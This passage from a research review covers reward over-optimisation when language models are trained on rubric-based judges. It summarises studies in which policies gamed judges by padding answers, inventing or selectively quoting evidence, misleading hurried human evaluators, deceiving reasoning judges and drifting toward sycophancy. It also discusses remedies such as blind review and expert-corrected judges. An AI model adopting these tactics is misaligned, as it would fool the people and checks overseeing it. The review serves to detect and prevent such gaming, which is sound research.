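The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. These mistakes are a problem for interpretive tasks. A criterion such as "cites evidence that supports the reading it argues for" keeps the parts of an interpretation connected, but it is also a compound requirement, and judges often mark such requirements as met when a response satisfies only part of them.

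The panel's marks can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with human experts' pass-or-fail marks using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge about 75. By this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel, so some of the exploitation recorded in its runs may be disagreement between equally good judges. The researchers also ran each combination of judge and subject only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

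### When the criteria leave something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers to 500 prompts from the original model and from the medical model trained with the strong judge. When the same three panel models judged each pair with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

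| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to what the rubrics rewarded. They classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of a fault. People can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

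The same thing could happen with a rubric that gives points for mentioning the transfer requests, the missed breakfasts, the quiet ward and the blackout blinds. A model could earn every point by listing everything the nurse said, without arguing for any interpretation.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, because the researchers never changed the balance of the criteria while keeping everything else the same. They compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), which suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

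Two other details weaken the case. The instructions for judging without a rubric were to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it penalizes the trained model's habits, so the 78.4% partly reflects the instructions. The overall rating also fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults to avoid. But the model never trained on those criteria, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall.

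*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training on one criterion can lower overall quality. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained each of several story-writing models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development, for 200 steps. The models kept improving, on average, on their own criterion, but overall story quality improved only until about step 100, then declined. Language models judged both the individual criteria and overall quality, so human readers might put the turning point elsewhere.

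### When a poor answer persuades the expert

The best-known experiment on misled evaluators is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program.

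Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
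| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Models invented evidence before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. The trained models also picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and they contradicted themselves less. An output claiming that the nurse loves nights could do all three.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the passage experiments with the full text, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose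 from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are still evidence that a model trained on a poor reward can fool careful readers who have little time, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. In interpretive work, a judge model that scores readings of the nurse's remark without the full interview is in the same position as that reward model. Providing the interview would let the judge check the evidence. However, the passage questions had right answers that the judge could learn to recognise, and interpretive questions have no such answers.

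Later work supports parts of the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased the share of responses rated perfect to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators notice fewer errors as answers become more fluent and plausible.

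Asking evaluators for their reasons doesn't guarantee that they understand their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online annotators to choose between pairs of AI answers and explain why. Four times each, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The annotators were not experts and had no stake in the answers. An expert who had just argued for resignation would probably notice if the page presented adaptation as their choice, but might miss a swap between two similar versions of resignation.

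Wu also tested how easily a developer would notice bad choices in the data. Reversing 10% of the preferences at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Persuasive answers could do more harm than random errors, because the errors they cause all favour the same kind of writing, so collecting more judgements wouldn't cancel them out.

### How a taste for agreement grows

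Sycophancy, or telling users what they already believe, is a form of persuasion that needs no clever argument. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it as agreeing with a user's false belief. They worked out that training makes it more common when, among the original model's answers to such a user, those that agree tend to get higher reward.

A slight bias among judges can have a large effect. Suppose they prefer an answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time when it competes with one that corrects the user. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is

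log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

With a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in reward between agreeing and disagreeing. Here that factor is about 58 when β is 0.1. A model that originally agreed half the time would agree 98% of the time after training, even though the judges preferred agreement only 60% of the time.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. This works best when the developer knows that the user is wrong. But a hospital manager who hints that staff are coping may be right about the nurse, because adaptation is an admissible reading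 of the interview. A penalty for interpretive tasks should therefore apply only to agreement that the interview doesn't support, and a judge or an expert would have to identify it.

### Whether interpretation is more exposed

Interpretive work seems especially vulnerable to persuasive answers. The argument runs:

1. People learn to distrust a persuasive source by finding out that it was wrong.
2. In interpretive work, no later fact shows that a reading was wrong.
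3. Experts will therefore keep approving persuasive but poor readings, and training will make such readings more common.

The first step has good experimental support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistants that were always right persuaded them 67% of the time and those that were always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistants that were always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and those that were always right 38% of the time.

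These participants were not experts on the questions, and the researchers chose questions that people often got wrong. Experts on interviews may be better at resisting bad arguments. In the same experiments, true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer, so experts might be harder to mislead if they reach their own interpretation before reading the model's.

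The second step is too strong, because researchers can expose a poor reading even if no event ever reveals what the nurse meant. In the passage questions used by Wen and colleagues, the right answers came from groups of three to five people who had read without a time limit, so other people's slower reading exposed the evaluators' mistakes. Researchers can arrange a slower reading of an interview too, and they can also check parts of an interpretation against the transcript.

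### What partial checks can catch

The simplest check is to have a program search the transcript for every quotation in every output. Experts may not check quotations themselves. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check the citations in a system's answers, while others found mistakes by accident.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward that combines checks of this kind with a judge model. When a program can test a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant part of the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. The judge model grades the remaining criteria. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, as with the vetoes in Huang and colleagues' rubrics. On questions about images, this reward raised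 average scores across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking only the final answer, and fewer bad answers received credit.

A developer could make accurate quotation an essential criterion for interpretations. An output containing an invented complaint about the manager would then receive no reward, however well argued it was. But the claim that the nurse loves nights would pass, because the nurse did say the ward was pleasant after midnight.

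To catch selective quotation, an expert can read the interview once and list the passages that any interpretation must address. Here the list would include the nurse's statement about welcoming a day post. A program can then check whether each output about the interview quotes these passages, but deciding whether the output deals with them properly still takes judgement. A model could learn to quote the nurse's statement and dismiss it in half a sentence, and a judge that matches too loosely would accept this.

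Blind review can catch more kinds of problems. Experts who played no part in designing the reward compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. Because they don't use the rubric, they can notice faults it omits as well as criteria the judge misapplied. They are less reliable at noticing persuasion, since a fluent argument may convince them as well as the judge. Giving some reviewers a few minutes and others as long as they need would help to detect this. If training raises approval only among the hurried reviewers, the model has probably become more persuasive without becoming better. None of the experiments above tested interpretations this way.

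These checks catch many of the faults that make a reading inadmissible, such as invented evidence and ignored passages. They can't settle a choice between two well-supported readings, but an expert who changes their reading from resignation to adaptation because of a good argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The greatest remaining danger is a reading that passes every check but gives too much weight to weak evidence, because only an expert's judgement can detect that.

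### Remedies that keep the same reward

Using a stronger judge has the best-documented effect. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubrics, rated the trained models below the original. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points out of 7 in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge.

Stronger judges can also fail in less obvious ways. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately, using a much larger model as the standard of quality. When policies were trained with the immediate judges, their rewards rose while their scores from the larger model fell, and adding rubrics didn't solve the problem. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with the larger model, but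 by producing outputs that deceived both the reasoning judges and the larger model. One 8-billion-parameter policy used the same kind of deception to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judged by GPT-4.1. High scores from a second judge model, or from a panel of them, therefore can't replace having people read the outputs.

Since rubrics mostly reward outputs for what they include, negative criteria, which penalize what outputs should not include, are a natural addition. Huang and colleagues added some after their writing model began exploiting its rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues only propose testing them, so the effect of negative criteria alone remains unknown. They may also be harder to apply. A judge can find a mention of the transfer requests in one sentence, but it has to compare every claim with the interview to confirm that an output asserts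 no motive without evidence.

Developers can also stop training before quality falls, if they can tell when that is. The training reward is no guide, because it peaked at or near the end of every run by Mahmoud and colleagues. They propose the self-internalisation gap, which measures how closely the model's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric. The model writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric:

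gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap in log-probability is log(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22 per token. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown the rubric. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. It can also be computed without an outside judge.

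Stopping at the right time helped only slightly, however. Across three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, while stopping when the training reward peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap also can't be used to detect what a rubric leaves out, because its target is answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving up to the final model, even though judges without the rubric liked that model less than the original.

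These measurements also revealed an option that needs no training, which is to show the model the criteria. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without them. Many of the criteria named the facts a good answer needed, so seeing them was partly like seeing the answers. But a developer can put a general criterion, such as answering the strongest passage against the reading, in the prompt without revealing the answer.

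A KL penalty is the traditional safeguard, but it helped little in these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak one and still saw over-optimisation, while Liu and colleagues found no improvement from adding one. In the fiction experiments, a penalty cut the trained model's win rate over the original from 73.9% to 50.5% on one benchmark, removing almost all the benefit of training.

Motwani and colleagues had more success by comparing stories in pairs and introducing the criteria in stages. A frozen copy of the original model judged the pairs, and every 100 steps the researchers added a new criterion to the reward and gave it half the weight. On the same benchmark, scoring stories separately against a fixed rubric produced a 57.5% win rate over the original model. Pairwise judging raised this to 69.6%, and adding the criteria in stages raised it to 73.9%. Three professional annotators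 preferred the final model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, though they didn't compare them with stories from the models trained on a fixed rubric. The researchers chose the criteria and the schedule before training, so the method can't respond to a shortcut nobody anticipated.

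## Updating the reward as the model changes

Developers can't anticipate every shortcut before training, so in adaptive refinement, experts judge the policy's current outputs, the developer changes the reward to reflect their judgements, and training continues. Suppose that after 300 steps, every reading of the nurse's remark begins with a long list of quotations, which the rubric doesn't penalise. Experts can object to these lists when they see them, and the developer can change the reward to penalise them.

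Mahmoud and colleagues showed how a policy exploits a fixed judge and a fixed rubric. A judge can also become less reliable because the policy's outputs no longer resemble those the judge was built to score. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this with proposals for training language models, which researchers can test by running them. A fixed reward model gave useful feedback at first, but from step 96 the proposals it favoured were, on average, worse than the others in their group. A version recalibrated during training kept favouring better proposals.

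### Four things feedback can change

Suppose an expert tells the model, "You ignored what the nurse said about the quiet ward." This comment could change four different things.

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | The model rewrites its reading | Until the conversation ends | The expert who commented |
| The prompt | The developer adds a standing instruction to address contrary evidence | Until someone edits the instruction | Everyone who uses the model with that prompt |
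| The reward | The judge model starts marking down readings that ignore contrary evidence | Until the next update or the end of training | Nobody, until the policy trains on it |
| The policy's weights | Training makes such readings less probable | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Everyone who uses the model |

If feedback changes only one answer, the next user may get a reading with the same omission. Using the feedback to change the model's weights avoids this. The method in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, for example, needs a small amount of written feedback during training, and users don't have to repeat it afterwards. But a misguided comment that would spoil one answer in a conversation can affect every interpretation the model writes if it is built into the reward.

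### Training, checking and correcting

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested adaptive refinement on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger language models served as the expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the research plans. The expert critiqued each output in detail and scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy reward came from a judge built from the same model as the policy, so the judge was much weaker than the expert.

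Using a model as the expert let the researchers do something that would be impractical with people, which was to have the expert score every output during training. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured the other methods against these gains:

performance gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (score with full expert supervision − starting score)

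A method that raises the story score by about 14 points therefore recovers 35% of the gap. The researchers manually stopped the fully supervised runs when the outputs began to converge on one kind, so recovering 100% of the gap means matching the score at that point rather than writing the best possible story.

Training on the original judge alone recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall. Even this required the expert, because one couldn't tell from the judge's own scores when to stop training.

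The researchers then used the expert's feedback to correct the judge. When they did this through the judge's prompt, the cycle ran as follows:

1. Train the policy on the proxy reward for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert grade 100 of its new outputs.
3. If the expert's average score hasn't clearly fallen, return to step 1.
4. If it has, stop and collect written feedback on fresh outputs.
5. Update the judge's prompt with this feedback and resume training.

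The researchers checked this often because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. They also tried fine-tuning the judge on the expert's feedback. The fine-tuned judges were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for scores to fall.

### Changing the judge's prompt or its weights

The table shows how much of the gap each use of feedback recovered, and how many fewer expert judgements it needed than full supervision.

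| Use of the expert's feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the policy's prompt, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Improving the judge's prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

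To improve the judge's prompt, the expert model compared its grades for ten outputs with the judge's and wrote a rubric. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, tested them against 800 expert-graded outputs, and averaged the scores from the best three. The first correction helped, but later ones added little. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has been trained against a judge, changing the judge's prompt is no longer enough to correct it.

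For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the judge's original prompt, which had recovered 39%. Haiku was a much better judge to begin with, so it may have had less to learn from written guidance. Fine-tuning worked well in both settings, but the story judge needed thousands of gradings before it improved. Training it on a small number initially made it agree less with the expert.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the improvement came from the updated judges or just from longer training. They restarted training from the original story model with each round's judge. Training with the second- or third-round judge recovered the whole gap, but training with the first-round judge, which had learned only from the untrained model's stories, did not. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the untrained model's, but the later judges did better on stories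 from a policy that had trained for several hundred steps. The later judges had also seen more examples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of newer stories from that of more data.

This result also suggests that a developer can recover from over-optimisation by keeping the corrected judge and discarding the damaged policy, though this means repeating the training.

### Comments and bare scores

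Experts take much longer to write a critique than to give a score, so it matters whether the judge learns more from critiques. Ye and Benton compared three kinds of training data for the story judge.

In the first method, the judge read a story with the expert's critique, reasoning about the score, and final score, then wrote its own assessment. The researchers removed assessments that mentioned the expert's material and trained the judge to produce the rest from the story alone. The second method used the same procedure but showed the judge only the expert's critique, so it had to work out the score itself. Both methods started with 3,000 expert judgements, added 1,500 at each update, and recovered about 80% of the gap. Showing the judge the expert's scores as well as the critiques made no measurable difference.

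The third judge learned only from scores, with an extra output layer that predicted the expert's score directly. It started with 20,000 judgements, more than six times as many as the others. The policy still over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but it soon fell again.

An expert's comment may help because it gives reasons that apply to other outputs. If an expert writes that an interpretation treats the two transfer requests as proof of fear, a judge can look for the same mistake elsewhere. A score of 55 could reflect that mistake or clumsy prose. A judge that sees only scores may learn to associate high marks with length or polish, which a policy can easily produce.

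But the judges trained on comments wrote an assessment before giving a score, whereas the one trained on scores returned a number immediately. Some of its weakness may come from not reasoning first. To separate this effect from that of the feedback type, researchers would have to train a judge that reasons in text but learns only whether its final scores match the expert's. They would also need to test more than one model and task, since this comparison used only Qwen3-8B and stories, with one or two runs per method.

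The result is encouraging for interpretive work, even if reasoning accounts for part of it. An expert who can't honestly rank resignation and adaptation on one scale can still explain what is wrong with a particular argument for either. But the judge still has to produce a number, so the problem of ranking them moves from the expert to the judge.

### Predicting whether a judge will help

Before training on a judge, a developer would like to know whether raising its scores will also raise the expert's. Ye and Benton derive an approximate test:

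1. Training changes the probability of an output y by about η π(y) A(y), where π(y) is its current probability, A(y) is its advantage under the judge, and η is the size of the update.
2. If R(y) is the expert's score, the expert's average score therefore changes by about η Σ π(y) A(y) R(y).
3. This sum is the average of A(y) × R(y) over the policy's outputs, so the expert's score should rise if the average is positive.

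Replacing the expert's scores with advantages puts both sets of advantages on the same scale. Their average product for each prompt is then their correlation, and averaging this over prompts gives the advantage correlation.

Suppose the judge scores four readings of the nurse's remark 8, 6, 6 and 4, while the expert scores them 8, 4, 6 and 6. The judge's advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the expert's are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Multiplying them in pairs gives 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average to a correlation of 0.5. Training on the judge makes the first reading more probable and the fourth less probable. The expert scores the first reading two points higher than the fourth, so the expert's average score should rise, even though the judge doesn't penalize the second reading, which the expert likes least.

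Calculating the correlation within each prompt matters because GRPO only compares outputs for the same prompt. A judge and an expert might both generally score interpretations of one interview higher than those of another. This would raise the overall correlation between their scores but wouldn't help GRPO.

In the experiments, a higher advantage correlation was a useful reason to choose one judge over another built the same way, but it was less reliable for predicting how the expert's scores would change. Predictions based on it were usually too optimistic, and some judges had a positive correlation with the expert while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that serious faults such as incoherence or excessive length can cause a sudden collapse, which a calculation based on small changes would miss. The correlation also fell during training, faster with judges that were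 easier to exploit, so a developer has to keep measuring it. A clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert judgements.

### The budget of expert time

If a person needs 20 minutes to read an output and write useful comments, 3,000 judgements take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. Improving the story judge's prompt took 3,000 judgements in total and recovered about a third of the gap. The fine-tuning run that needed the fewest judgements used 3,000 in its first batch and more in later batches.

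The reported savings imply that full supervision of the story model took about 150,000 judgements. At 20 minutes each, that would be 50,000 hours. Recovering 80% of the gap with 20 times fewer judgements would take about 2,500 hours, and recovering all of it with 3 times fewer would take about 16,700. Both are large reductions, but even 2,500 hours is a lot of work for a small field. The safety researchers in *TASTE* spent about six minutes on each proposal, and at that pace 3,000 judgements would take 300 hours. However, their agreement was barely better than chance, so judging this quickly may not save time overall.

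In the runs that improved the judge's prompt, most of the budget went on choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, since each rubric needed only ten graded outputs. A single check of 100 outputs would take 33 person-hours. Five experts could finish it in a long working day, but training would have to pause while they read.

Experts could save time by judging several interpretations of the same interview together. The 800 graded stories used to compare rubrics consisted of 16 stories for each of 50 prompts. If an expert spends 15 of the 20 minutes reading the interview and 5 judging the interpretation, judging 800 interpretations separately would take 267 hours. With 16 interpretations for each of 50 interviews, reading each interview only once would reduce this to 79 hours. However, experts who read 16 interpretations in a row may start to judge them by how new they seem.

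Choosing which outputs to send to the expert is a less certain way to save time. Ye and Benton tried picking the outputs on which the judge's scores varied most, or on which the judge disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced better prompts than random selection. *RLTHF* (2025) reports gains from having humans annotate examples that a model has labelled wrongly. The results may differ because *RLTHF* trains a reward model on the corrected labels, whereas a prompt can use only a few examples.

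### Letting a model revise the rubric

Because expert time is expensive, several projects have a language model revise the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with criteria written by people. For each prompt, a model compares eight pairs of outputs, each with one output from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria. One of these was that responses should avoid listing too much.

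With the human-written criteria alone, the trained Qwen2.5-7B won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the general test of response quality. Adding criteria during training raised this to 55.0%. After correction for answer length, the improvement was smaller, from 28.0% to 30.4%. Comparing outputs in pairs worked better than having the model look at one output at a time, which gave 48.1% before the length correction.

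Rezaei and colleagues also show mathematically why missing criteria matter. They compare the update that the true reward would produce with the one that the incomplete rubric produces, and prove that

size of the difference ≤ K × total weight of the missing criteria

where K depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and that the new criteria really belong in it. In interpretive work, both assumptions are doubtful. If the earlier policy read the nurse's remark as adaptation and the current one reads it as resignation, the comparing model might add "recognises that the nurse has given up" as a criterion. That would turn a change in the policy's habits into a standard of quality.

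*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises rubrics while training a model to search for sources and write long reports. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the current outputs and writes criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, a new criterion can penalise copying sources word for word to improve a citation score. The system discards new criteria on which every output gets the same mark, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their marks, and keeps the highest. Without these evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued.

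Keeping the criteria that best separate outputs makes sense for GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward between outputs. But a yes-or-no score has the largest standard deviation when half the outputs meet the criterion. If half the outputs give resignation as the interpretation and half give adaptation, a criterion that rewards either interpretation would rank at the top, whether or not experts think that interpretation is better. Shao and colleagues also keep a permanent set of criteria for each prompt. In interpretive tasks, experts could use such a set to protect requirements like accurate quotation, which might otherwise be removed once every output meets them.

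A developer can revise a rubric only when it stops distinguishing between outputs, rather than at every step. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, first tested a fixed schedule that alternated between training the policy and training the rubric writer. At step 1,000, 44% of groups of outputs had identical scores and provided no signal, up from 27% at step 400. Their own method, RACE, skips such a group if its outputs are nearly the same. If the outputs differ, it treats the equal scores as a failure of the rubric and trains the rubric writer to distinguish them.

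RACE did well on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but in interpretation, different outputs sometimes deserve equal scores. A rubric that gives the same mark to strong arguments for resignation and adaptation may be working correctly, but RACE would train the rubric writer to favour one of them. A developer could instead use RACE's check to find groups of tied outputs and ask experts whether the ties are right.

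*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that revising rubrics during training addresses only behaviour the policy has already shown. Its method simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training begins, and it can be combined with later revisions. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. This would suit interpretive tasks if experts had written the original rubric, because a model could then improve the wording without changing the experts' standard.

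### Directing feedback at part of an answer

Feedback can also change how much training affects each part of an output. Basic GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, even if an expert or judge has identified one bad sentence. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use feedback that locates specific errors to train a model that builds interactive web applications. Their rubrics stay fixed during training, but when an application fails a requirement, a language model finds the code that probably caused the failure.

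If the application scored below its group's average, the update weights faulty code three times as much as unaffected code, and related code 1.5 times as much. If it scored above average, its faulty sections keep a weight of 1 and the rest gets 1.2. The model still learns from a good application that contains mistakes, but less from the mistaken parts.

These weights raised the average pass rate from 33.00% to 41.25%. Penalising faulty code even in above-average applications gave 37.00%, so it helped to keep the corrections consistent with how each application compared overall with the others. An expert's comment could supply similar weights for interpretations. If an argument for resignation contains an invented complaint about the manager, the developer could apply more of the correction to that sentence. This would work less well for faults that can't be traced to a particular sentence,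 such as failing to mention the quiet ward or drawing a conclusion that a series of reasonable sentences doesn't support.

### When the expert is a person

Searches found no published training runs in which human specialists updated the reward partway through. Some companies may have done this without reporting it. The closest examples use other kinds of annotators or involve experts at a different stage.

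*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes updating reward models and policies weekly with new feedback from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset, though the updated models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. In *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), professional annotators compared outputs over three rounds, partly to correct the reward model where the policy had exploited it. Neither project used specialists in interpreting a particular kind of material.

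In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a judge model generates its criteria from a set of principles. Human experts audit and approve changes to these principles before training, after which the principles stay fixed. This uses expert time efficiently, because one approved principle affects many later judgements. On Chinese-language comparisons, principles adapted to the domain raised the judge's agreement with people from 80.9% to 82.3%.

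In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interview simulated patients, with another model grading the transcripts. Afterwards, 32 psychiatrists played patients and another 15 scored the interviews without knowing which model had conducted them. The trained model scored higher than the original in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs, but it recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of its interviews. Psychiatrists' comments on those failures could help improve the grading model for another round of training.

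The main limitation of Ye and Benton's study is that its expert was a language model with a fairly steady standard. The model's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but it always followed the same instructions, which told it to dislike clichés and explicit philosophising. Averaging over 100 outputs reduces this random variation to about half a point, but it wouldn't remove a difference in standards between human experts.

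Suppose two experts' advantages have a correlation of r, and a judge learns to predict the average of their advantages perfectly. Its correlation with each expert is then

√((1 + r) / 2)

If the experts' judgements are unrelated, so that r is 0, the judge's scores still have a correlation of 0.71 with each expert's. Training on the average can then satisfy both experts to some extent. But on the panel, Expert 1 scored resignation, ambivalence and adaptation at 10, 6 and 0, while Expert 2 scored them at 0, 6 and 10. Their scores have a correlation of −0.97, so even a perfect judge of their average would have a correlation of only 0.11 with each. More feedback wouldn't fix this, because the judge already matches the average. The developer would need separate rewards for the two approaches, or a reward limited to the points on which the experts agree.

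The expert's standards can also change. Ye and Benton's stopping rule compares the expert's average score at different times, so an expert who became stricter about every output could stop a run that was going well, while one who became more lenient could hide a real decline. Their method also reuses earlier gradings to choose new prompts for the judge. If the expert has since changed their mind about what "any more" implies, the judge will be tested against a view the expert no longer holds.

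Developers can detect some of this by mixing old outputs into each new batch without telling the expert which are which. If the expert scores the old outputs lower than before, the standard has probably changed, but if only the new outputs score lower, the policy has probably got worse. At 20 minutes each, twenty old outputs would add less than seven hours to a check. When the standard has changed, the developer should ask the expert why before updating the judge. The expert may have improved the standard after noticing something in the interview, or may have been persuaded by reading a hundred fluent arguments for resignation. In the second case, new feedback would train the judge to reward the same arguments.
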